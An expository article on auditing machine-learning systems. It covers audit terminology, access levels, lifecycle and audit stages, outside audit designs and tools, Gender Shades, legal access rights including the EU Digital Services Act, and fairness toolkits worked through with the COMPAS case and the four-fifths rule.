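# Tools and frameworks for auditing machine-learning systems, and the audit stages they cover

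## What an audit of a machine-learning system is, and its stages

An audit of a machine-learning system is a systematic assessment of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims, criteria or standards. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour largely from patterns in data, so reading the code rarely reveals how they will treat a given person. Companies audit their own systems, and regulators, journalists, academics and hired firms audit systems made by others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the usual reasons: to check compliance with a law, to certify a product against an industry standard, to confirm a maker's claims, to monitor an organisation's internal practices or to find vulnerabilities. Most auditors use tools for part of the work, from software that calculates fairness statistics to printed checklists.

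For example, a vendor might train a model on records of past hiring to rank job applicants, then sell it to an employer. The model sorts each application into a job category and gives it a score between 0 and 1, and applicants who score above a cut-off go through to a recruiter. The vendor promises in its brochure that the model treats men and women alike.

### Test, evaluation and audit

A test produces one measurement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for checking products and organisations against requirements, defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. Suppose a tester runs 100 applications from women and 100 from men through the ranking model, and 30 women and 40 men clear the cut-off. The test's only output is the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, 0.75.

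Evaluation means interpreting measurements. A ratio of 0.75 is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law that flags ratios below 0.8. But the sample is small, and even if the model actually passed men and women at the same rate, about one such test in seven would show a gap of ten percentage points or more. With 200 applications from each sex and the same percentages, about one in 28 would.

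In an audit, somebody judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor must state the scope and limits of that judgement. The paper is about robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, and it says that evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to another. The same caution applies to the brochure, since a good result for warehouse jobs would establish little about nursing jobs. An auditor would ask whether the 200 applications resemble those the employer receives, whether the tester used the employer's cut-off and the version of the model on sale, and whether "alike" should mean equal selection rates.

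Cen and Alur frame the auditor's judgement as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. Much of the result is left open until whoever commissions the audit settles who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the model treats the sexes alike, the 200 applications do not overturn the presumption at the usual 5% threshold, and the vendor passes. If the auditor presumes bias until the vendor demonstrates a ratio of at least 0.8, the same 200 applications are not enough to demonstrate this, and the vendor fails.

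The vocabulary is not settled either. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, uses "test" only for a pass-or-fail check on a single case, such as whether the output has the right format, and "evaluation" for anything that yields a score over many cases. The count of 30 women and 40 men would be an evaluation under that definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes include both.

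Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define "audit" more narrowly. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults. "Assurance" also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. The wider sense is more useful for describing tools, since many tools serve both purposes.

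### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, the auditors work for the audited organisation but are not on the development team. For the ranking model, they could be the vendor's compliance department. When developers check their own work, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call it an evaluation or an assurance exercise. In an external audit, the auditors are from outside the organisation, such as a university group or a newspaper.

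A third-party audit is an external audit by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. The employer is outside the vendor and might well examine the model before buying it, but it has a user's interest in the result, and ISO/IEC call such an examination a second-party activity. They count a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control as a first party, like the vendor itself. Other definitions differ. Cen and Alur use "external" for an auditor under contract to the audited organisation and "third-party" for one who is not, so regulators and journalists count as third parties. Kim and colleagues apply "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes the vendor's compliance department. To interpret the label "third-party audit" on a report, a reader therefore needs to know who paid for the work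 and who controlled it.

Internal auditors can usually get access to the data, code and staff, and they can have faults repaired before release. Outsiders trust them less, partly because organisations seldom share the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Organisations can also use an audit to make a system look acceptable without examining what matters, a practice called audit washing. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of measuring the accuracy of software that predicts "trustworthiness" without asking whether anyone should build such software.

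External auditors are more independent than internal ones but have less access to the system. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. One, from a civil-society group, complained that companies usually give access only to people willing to praise the technology. External auditors also tend to start late. Verma and colleagues warn that when these auditors find a fault after deployment, the harm may spread further before anyone fixes it.

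### What each kind of access can establish

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. For the ranking model, the auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the first name or adding a two-year gap in employment, and compare the scores. Any consistent difference comes from the model itself. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Training data or a description of the training procedure can't replace it, because the same data and procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. The auditor can also run black-box queries before release and with invented applicants, and can reuse the procedure on a competitor's model that takes the same kind of input.

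Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, since nobody can try every possible application. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also do not show why the vendor built the model as it did, which matters where the law takes intent into account.

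White-box access lets the auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) and gradients (how the output would shift if the input changed slightly). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). An auditor of the ranking model could use gradients to search for applications whose score drops sharply after a trivial edit, while a black-box auditor would have to guess.

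The auditor could also check whether the model infers applicants' sex from their hobbies or schools, by training a simple classifier to predict sex from the activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than many matched applications would be. Casper and colleagues make this argument about a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit its users' politics. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about sex, but the auditor must still find out whether it affects the score. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and exposes some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output.

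Outside-the-box access covers information about how a system was developed and deployed, including code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor might learn from these that the vendor trained the model on ten years of hires at a firm that employed almost only men, or that recruiters never open an application below the twentieth place. This material helps to explain a result and shows what the vendor knew, but it cannot establish how the finished model scores any applicant.

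Cen and Alur give a real example of what an audit can catch. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it. Such an audit requires that the records exist. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the properties that make an audit possible, including logs and traceable data. If a vendor never stored its scores, no one can audit the past decisions based on them.

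Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur less than they seem to. Cen and Alur think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary, but they treat black-box access as a minimum and admit that it has blind spots. For the ranking model, a well-documented set of matched applications can refute the brochure's claims, but an auditor needs to see more than scores to support them.

### Two scales of stages

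Accounts of auditing tools involve two sequences of stages, one for the system's life and one for the auditor's work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides a system's life into nine stages, and Ojewale and colleagues divide the auditor's work into seven.

| Scale | Stage | With the applicant-ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Value proposition | The employer asks whether a model would improve on recruiters reading every application |
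| Lifecycle | Problem formulation | The vendor turns "good applicant" into something measurable |
| Lifecycle | Data collection | The vendor gathers past applications and hiring decisions |
| Lifecycle | Data processing | The vendor cleans the records and converts them into model inputs |
| Lifecycle | Statistical modelling | The vendor chooses a type of model and fits it to the data |
| Lifecycle | Testing | The vendor checks that the software runs correctly on all sorts of applications |
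| Lifecycle | Validation | The vendor checks accuracy and fairness against thresholds for release |
| Lifecycle | Deployment | The employer builds the scores into its hiring routine |
| Lifecycle | Monitoring | The employer watches for worsening results as jobs and applicants change |
| Audit | Harms discovery | The auditor finds out who uses the model and whom it might hurt |
| Audit | Standards identification and management | The auditor settles the criteria, such as the four-fifths rule |
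| Audit | Transparency infrastructure | The vendor offers a controlled interface to the model or its data |
| Audit | Data collection | The auditor gathers scores, for instance with matched applications |
| Audit | Performance analysis | The auditor calculates and explains selection rates and errors |
| Audit | Audit communication | The auditor presents the findings to people outside the audit |
| Audit | Advocacy | Applicants' groups use the findings to press for changes |

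"Data collection" names both a lifecycle stage, in which the vendor collects material to build or check the model, and an audit stage, in which the auditor collects evidence about how the model affects people. Kuehnert and colleagues also define the lifecycle stage "testing" narrowly, as checking whether the software functions, and leave fairness to validation. The audit stages don't have to follow a strict sequence. Transparency infrastructure and data collection are alternative ways to get evidence, so if the vendor refuses to provide an interface, the auditor may go straight to collecting scores from applicants. An audit can take place before deployment, after it, or both.

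The lifecycle stages a tool covers do not determine which audit stages it covers. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, a list of questions for teams that build AI systems, covers all nine lifecycle stages in the classification by Kuehnert and colleagues, but Ojewale and colleagues place it in a single audit stage, standards identification and management. The vendor could work through every question on it without measuring how the model ranks women. An auditor can use Selenium, a program that operates a web browser automatically, to submit hundreds of applications through the employer's website. This belongs to the data collection stage of an audit, but Selenium does not help the auditor determine whether a biased ranking began in problem formulation, the training records or the modelling.

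Partial coverage of the lifecycle can mislead as well. AI Fairness 360, an IBM software library for measuring and reducing bias, falls under performance analysis on the audit scale. Kuehnert and colleagues find that it addresses data processing, modelling and testing. It does not cover deployment. The researchers cite work on child-abuse hotlines in which staff reached different decisions from the same algorithmic output. Two recruiters could also reach different decisions from the same fair ranking, and the library would not detect the difference.

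### Tools, frameworks and catalogues

An audit tool is software, a service, a template or another resource used to carry out part of an audit. An audit framework is a procedure that specifies what to examine, in what order, by whom and against what criteria. For the ranking model, a script that calculates selection rates is a tool. A plan for the compliance department to interview the developers, then run the script, then report to the board is a framework. Researchers disagree on whether frameworks count as tools. Ojewale and colleagues include them. Kuehnert and colleagues leave them out of their review because, they say, frameworks set out principles and high-level strategy, while tools supply concrete steps.

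A catalogue is a searchable collection of tools, sorted by purpose, stage, user or other labels. Ojewale and colleagues published one online that lists 390 tools by audit stage. An auditor who had the ranking model's scores but no method for analysing them could look under performance analysis and compare the tools listed there.

Catalogues that sort tools by lifecycle stage must choose between the stage in which people use a tool and the stage it addresses, because the two can differ. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and sets out its intended use, performance and limitations. The employer's recruiters would read the ranking model's card after deployment, but most of its content concerns modelling. Kuehnert and colleagues sort by the stage a tool addresses, and their example is the model card, which they place under statistical modelling. This rule can be hard to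 apply. Their own table of example tools also places model cards under problem formulation, data processing and validation.

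## Audits from outside: collecting evidence without the developer's help, since 2014

Outside audits of algorithms descend from the audit study, a field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a version for the job market, researchers send employers equivalent CVs from invented applicants, assign names such as Emily or Lakisha at random, and compare the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. They noted that a housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an audit of search engines is in practice an audit of Google, which has reason to resist. They therefore compared five ways of getting evidence from a company that may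 not want to give it.

### Five designs for auditing a platform

In a code audit, the auditor reads the algorithm. The precedent was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which placed American's own flights above shorter and cheaper ones. In 1984 US regulators ordered such systems to tell anyone who asked how they ranked flights and the weight given to each criterion. Such disclosure can expose an explicit rule that favours the owner. Sandvig and colleagues doubted it would achieve much with modern platforms. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and publication would help spammers as well as auditors. Code also behaves differently with different data. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did.

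In the second design, a survey, the auditor asks users what the platform showed them, or asks them to share their searches and results. A survey leaves the platform undisturbed and breaks no rules. It can reveal that poorer users see worse job advertisements, but the cause might be the algorithm, the advertisers' choices or the users' own earlier searches. The sample must include enough people from every group of interest. Memory is unreliable, and surveys on other subjects have had error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared answers with measured behaviour. Many people also don't want to discuss their health or income with a researcher.

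In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to a site and saves what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used a script to work through Netflix's web addresses and found that the company sorted films into 76,897 micro-genres. Scraping works well for cataloguing public information, but the script does not behave like a user, so it may miss whatever the site personalises. Like a survey, a scraping audit also has trouble establishing causes without random assignment.

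A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. It is the closest of the five to the original audit study, because the auditor decides what each fake user is like and can vary one trait at random. Sending matched applications to the ranking model would be a simple example. The method also works for traits that real people are reluctant to disclose, such as HIV status. However, the platform may recognise the fakes, and many false accounts may alter the behaviour of the algorithm under study. Invented people may also be implausible. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that altered inputs might not be realistic combinations for the system's actual users.

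The fifth design, the crowdsourced audit, replaces the programs with people. The auditor recruits volunteers, or pays workers through a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to run set searches and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, largely for legal reasons. Websites ban automated access, but a paid human is unlikely to trigger those bans. The researchers still thought it absurd that the law should treat the two differently. The auditor loses some control with this design, because any two people differ in more than one respect and each brings a browsing history that the platform may already know.

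### Gender Shades

The best-known early audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), fits none of the five designs exactly. It tested software that classifies a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold this software to developers, who could send in a photograph and get back a label. The auditors used it the same way. Unlike an auditor of a news feed, they knew the right answers because they supplied the photographs themselves.

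Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test set. Two existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a classifier could fail on darker skin and still score well. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the auditors grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the classifiers got wrong in spring 2017.

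| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall figures show almost none of this. Microsoft's classifier was right 93.7% of the time overall but misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Results by sex alone and by skin type alone would not have been enough either. Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men, so its poor average for darker skin came almost entirely from errors on women.

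Picture quality was an obvious confound, since the European portraits were generally sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. The classifiers misclassified none of the lighter-skinned women and between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women. This is good evidence against the picture-quality explanation, although the South African set contained only about 27 lighter-skinned women. It does not establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. The auditors suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Outsiders could not check this because the companies' documentation did not identify their training data.

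The auditors sent their findings to the companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018, by which time all three companies had released new versions. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its new version, while the outside auditors measured about 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its classifier was more than 99% confident.

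Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's classifier got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong, and the classifier from Kairos, a smaller firm, got 22.5% wrong. This suggests that naming a company makes a difference, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have been improving as well. The original paper contained enough information to rebuild the test, so the three named companies might also have tuned their products to it. The improvement also concerned only one task. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different one, matching pairs of photographs, and some produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

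### Tools for collecting evidence

Buolamwini and Gebru could examine a model on its own because it was sold as a component. Most outside auditors study a finished service, such as a video site or a social media feed, and need tools to record what it does.

Browser automation is the most general approach. Selenium, for example, can log in as a series of sock puppets and save the pages shown to each one. Custom scrapers do narrower jobs. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that templates exist but almost always need rewriting for each site, and that the finished scrapers "break all the time". A sudden change in the data may therefore reflect a change to the platform's algorithm or only a page redesign.

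Data donation updates the survey method described by Sandvig and colleagues. Volunteers let software record what a platform shows them, so the auditor no longer depends on their memories. Mozilla collected evidence about YouTube this way for its YouTube Regrets project. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, built its own tool, Citizen Browser, to gather data from users. Unlike data from sock puppets, donated data come from real people with real histories. But data donation still has the survey's other weaknesses: the donors may not resemble the platform's users in general, and the auditor can't assign them traits at random.

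Records requests work when a public body uses the system. In the United States, anyone can request documents under freedom of information laws, and the website MuckRock helps people file requests. ProPublica's journalists used a records request to get the scores for their 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. A private employer that uses a ranking model doesn't have to answer such requests.

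Raw data of this kind needs a lot of work before anyone can analyse it. One government auditor spent 90% of the effort working out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for this part of an audit.

### Who should control access

Instead of collecting evidence independently, auditors can use transparency infrastructure, such as a controlled interface that the developer runs. Of the 42 data-collection tools that Ojewale and colleagues analysed, 73.8% were open source and for-profit organisations had built 19.0%. Of the 12 transparency-infrastructure tools, three (25.0%) were open source and for-profit organisations had built nine (75.0%). The second group is small, but the contrast is large. Auditors who use transparency infrastructure therefore mostly depend on tools that companies built, and often on the company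 they are auditing.

One auditor complained in an interview that Reddit and Twitter had begun to charge for interfaces on which researchers relied, in Twitter's case "astronomical" amounts, and blamed the charges on AI developers who were scraping both sites for training data. Platforms also often ask applicants for data access to explain their purpose in advance, which gives the company time to prepare for the test. The data they provide may lack essential details, such as how the company drew the sample or which version of the model produced the results.

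The journalist whose scrapers kept breaking went further and called inside access a potential "trap", because a company shows visitors only what it chooses to. The journalist preferred to analyse outputs, since they are what affects people. That position is sound for a reporter who wants to show that a system does harm, but weaker for an auditor who has to explain the harm or determine who is responsible. For instance, the weight that Facebook gave to emoji reactions would have been very hard to work out from scraped feeds.

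Developer-run access has other advantages. A company can draw a random sample of all its users, while a donation project is limited to volunteers. The company can also identify the exact version of the model and allow controlled experiments on its own data, which another interviewee wanted. It can protect privacy better than a browser extension that copies a volunteer's feed, including friends' posts. Airbnb built Project Lighthouse, one of the 12 tools, to make sensitive data safer to share. Controlled access also addresses the concern about spammers, since the auditor can study the algorithm without publishing it.

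Most of the interviewees' objections concern the company's control over the interface, and would be much weaker if someone else controlled it. NIST's face recognition tests, which Ojewale and colleagues also class as transparency infrastructure, work roughly this way. Vendors submit their software, and the government agency chooses the photographs and publishes the results. The journalist wanted a compulsory, standardised interface that would let researchers try different user profiles and locations. An auditor at a start-up suggested an independent public archive of platform data. Auditors would still have reason to keep their scrapers, because a company's data are easier to trust when someone can compare them with what users see.

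### Legal risk

Collecting evidence independently can get auditors into legal trouble. In the United States the main worry has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues feared that a website could decide what counted as authorised through its terms of service. A lawyer had advised one of them that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must not break a platform's terms, so the results might have been hard to publish even if nobody sued.

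In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of researchers who wanted to use fake accounts to test algorithms for discrimination. One of them was Christian Sandvig, the lead author of the 2014 paper. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers did not risk prosecution. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but did not decide whether terms of service can ever determine what access is authorised.

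Neither ruling prevents a platform from closing an auditor's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with a data donation tool called Ad Observer. Ojewale and colleagues recount that Facebook first suggested a Federal Trade Commission privacy order had required it to do so, then dropped that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate. The privacy concern itself had some merit, and auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they also worried about breaking European data protection law. One civil-society auditor expected retaliation to increase once audits became threatening enough, and said that some organisations hire outside contractors partly to keep the legal risk away from their own staff.

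### Access as a legal right in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act has special rules for the largest platforms and search engines, those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026). Article 40 requires these companies to give researchers data through two routes.

The first covers data that are already public. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider this route before they ask for anything more. The Commission enforced the duty in December 2025, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, partly because X's terms barred researchers from scraping public data and its access procedures hindered them (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). For researchers who qualify, the law can thus override the kind of contractual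 ban that worried Sandvig and colleagues.

The second route gives researchers access to internal data, such as data on how a recommendation algorithm works. The European Commission (2025) published the detailed rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). A national regulator, not the platform, decides who counts as a "vetted researcher". According to the European Commission's answers to common questions (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

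The journalist in the interviews was very sceptical of this law before it took effect and would have preferred an exemption from the American hacking statute. Some of the doubts still apply, as newspaper reporters would not normally qualify as vetted researchers and applicants still have to describe their research in advance. A platform can object to a request, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*, the researcher and the regulator have little opportunity to check the objection, partly because platforms need not list all the data they hold. The start has also been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the rules took effect, and regulators were still assessing them.

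The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, its first such decision about a chatbot. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, so its duties towards researchers start around the end of December.

Outsiders who test a model by trying to make it misbehave usually need accounts, which the developer can close, as Facebook did with the Ad Observer team's. A right to request data does not protect these testers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which AI developers would promise not to sue outside testers who do safety research in good faith or suspend their accounts.

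## Fairness toolkits, since 2016

ProPublica's journalists had the scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not its code. They compared the scores with later arrests and concluded in May 2016 that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed this, citing a different measure. Over the next four years, the University of Chicago, IBM and Microsoft released free software that calculates the measures both sides used, along with dozens of others.

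### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists checked the scores. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of "higher risk", and counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and the matches were wrong in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they published.

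| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate: share labelled higher risk among people with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share labelled low risk among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest among people labelled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

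ProPublica relied on two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled "higher risk", and COMPAS missed white reoffenders far more often than black ones. Northpointe relied on what statisticians call predictive parity. People labeled "higher risk" were later arrested at similar rates whatever their race, so a judge could interpret the label in much the same way for everyone. Other critics of ProPublica made a related point about calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend equally often in each group.

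Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sides' measures with an identity that holds for any group and any cut-off:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, PPV its positive predictive value and FNR its false negative rate. The identity follows from counting the higher-risk labels. Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, so the program correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) of the group as higher risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly labeled higher risk by 1 − p, the share who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

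The problem comes from the term p/(1 − p), which is 1.06 for the black defendants and 0.65 for the white ones. If COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, its false positive rate would still be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones. If both error rates were instead 35% in both groups, the label would mean a 66% chance of a new arrest for a black defendant and 55% for a white one, and a judge would have a reason to treat the same label differently by race. As long as base rates differ, a program with predictive parity can equalise only one of the two error rates. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that critics had called too low.

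Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group. They also required people who reoffend to have the same average score in every group, and likewise people who do not. A score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. It can approximately meet them only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk.

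The identity explains why Northpointe could not have satisfied everyone, but it doesn't settle whether COMPAS was fair or give a reason to prefer Northpointe's measure. Chouldechova points out that when a higher score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that non-reoffenders in one group are treated more harshly, on average, than those in the other. A court that cares most about those people has grounds to side with ProPublica.

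ProPublica's data also contained an error. ProPublica meant to exclude people with less than two years of follow-up, but kept those who had reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflated the positive predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of new crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, which cannot be detected from the figures in the table.

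### What a toolkit calculates

AI Fairness 360 (from IBM), Aequitas (from the University of Chicago) and Fairlearn (begun at Microsoft) are Python libraries. With each, the user starts by supplying a table with one row per person. For the applicant-ranking model, the columns would hold the model's decision, the applicant's sex and, for some measures, the right answer, such as whether the applicant turned out to be suitable. AI Fairness 360 also requires the user to specify which decision is favourable and which group is privileged. Aequitas compares each group with a reference group that the user picks. Fairlearn can compare the groups with the highest and lowest values of a measure, without the user choosing a privileged or reference group.

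The software then counts correct and incorrect decisions in each group and summarizes the comparison in a few numbers. The demographic parity difference is the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest group's, so it can be calculated without knowing which decisions were correct. If "selection" means being labeled higher-risk, the difference for COMPAS is 0.24. The selection-rate ratio, which AI Fairness 360 lists as "disparate impact", is the lowest rate divided by the highest.

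Equalised odds requires groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, or 1 − FNR). Fairlearn calculates the gap in each rate and reports the larger one as the equalised odds difference. For COMPAS the gaps are 0.21 and 0.20, so the difference is 0.21.

AI Fairness 360 includes about 70 measures. A user who loads the COMPAS data can reproduce either ProPublica's case or Northpointe's, depending on which measure they select, and the software cannot determine which measure matters for the user's decision.

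### A worked example and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a tester submits 200 applications from women and 200 from men to the ranking model, and 60 women and 90 men clear the cut-off. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, so their ratio is 0.67 and the demographic parity difference is 0.15.

The estimated difference has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200), or 0.048. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.24. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

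If the tester had submitted only 20 applications from each sex, and 6 women and 9 men had passed, the ratio and the difference would be the same as before, but the interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.45. That range is compatible with a strong preference for men, equal treatment, or some preference for women.

The four-fifths rule comes from employee-selection guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it. The employer could still defend the procedure as job-related. A ratio above 0.8 could count against an employer if the gap was statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 might not if the sample was small.

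The ranking model's ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8 in both versions of the test. Only the larger version is much use as evidence, and its 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.51 to 0.87. The tester can be fairly confident that the model passes men more often than women, but less confident that the true ratio is below 0.8.

The ratio and the difference can also rank disparities differently. Selection rates of 80% and 95% differ by 0.15, as in the example, but pass the rule with a ratio of 0.84. Rates of 1% and 2% fail it because their ratio is 0.5, although they differ by only 0.01.

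The ratio is now used well beyond the 1978 guidelines. A New York City law requires auditors of hiring software to calculate it, and Aequitas by default accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models before deployment, uses 0.8 as a pass mark for models that predict income. One of those models, trained on the Adult set of American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, scored 0.12 for race. The data involve no selection decisions, and even a perfectly accurate model would reproduce any income gap in the records, so a low ratio is hard to interpret as a fault in the model.

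### Changing the model

Most toolkits also include methods meant to reduce a gap, which researchers call mitigation methods. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) divides them into those used before, during and after training.

AI Fairness 360 can adjust the data before training through reweighing, which makes some records count more than others. Suppose the vendor's training records cover 200 women, of whom an employer hired 60, and 200 men, of whom it hired 90. If hiring had nothing to do with sex, each group would have 75 hires. The software gives each hired woman a weight of 75/60, or 1.25, and each hired man a weight of 75/90, or about 0.83. It adjusts the rejected applicants in the same way, so the model learns from weighted data in which both sexes are hired at the same rate.

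The software can make fairness part of the training goal. One method, the prejudice remover, adds a penalty that grows as predictions depend more on the protected group. Fairlearn's main method retrains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the records on which the last version broke a chosen fairness limit. It then picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction, so two applicants with identical CVs could get different answers.

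After training, the software can change how the model's scores become decisions without changing the model. In the example, lowering the cut-off for women until 90 of the 200 pass would close the gap. This is the easiest fix for a buyer who cannot retrain the vendor's model. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, so an American employer could not legally use the result.

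The last step is the report. Aequitas marks each group as passing or failing each measure, based on a tolerance the user sets. Fairlearn produces tables and charts of results by group, and AI Fairness 360 can add short explanations of its figures.

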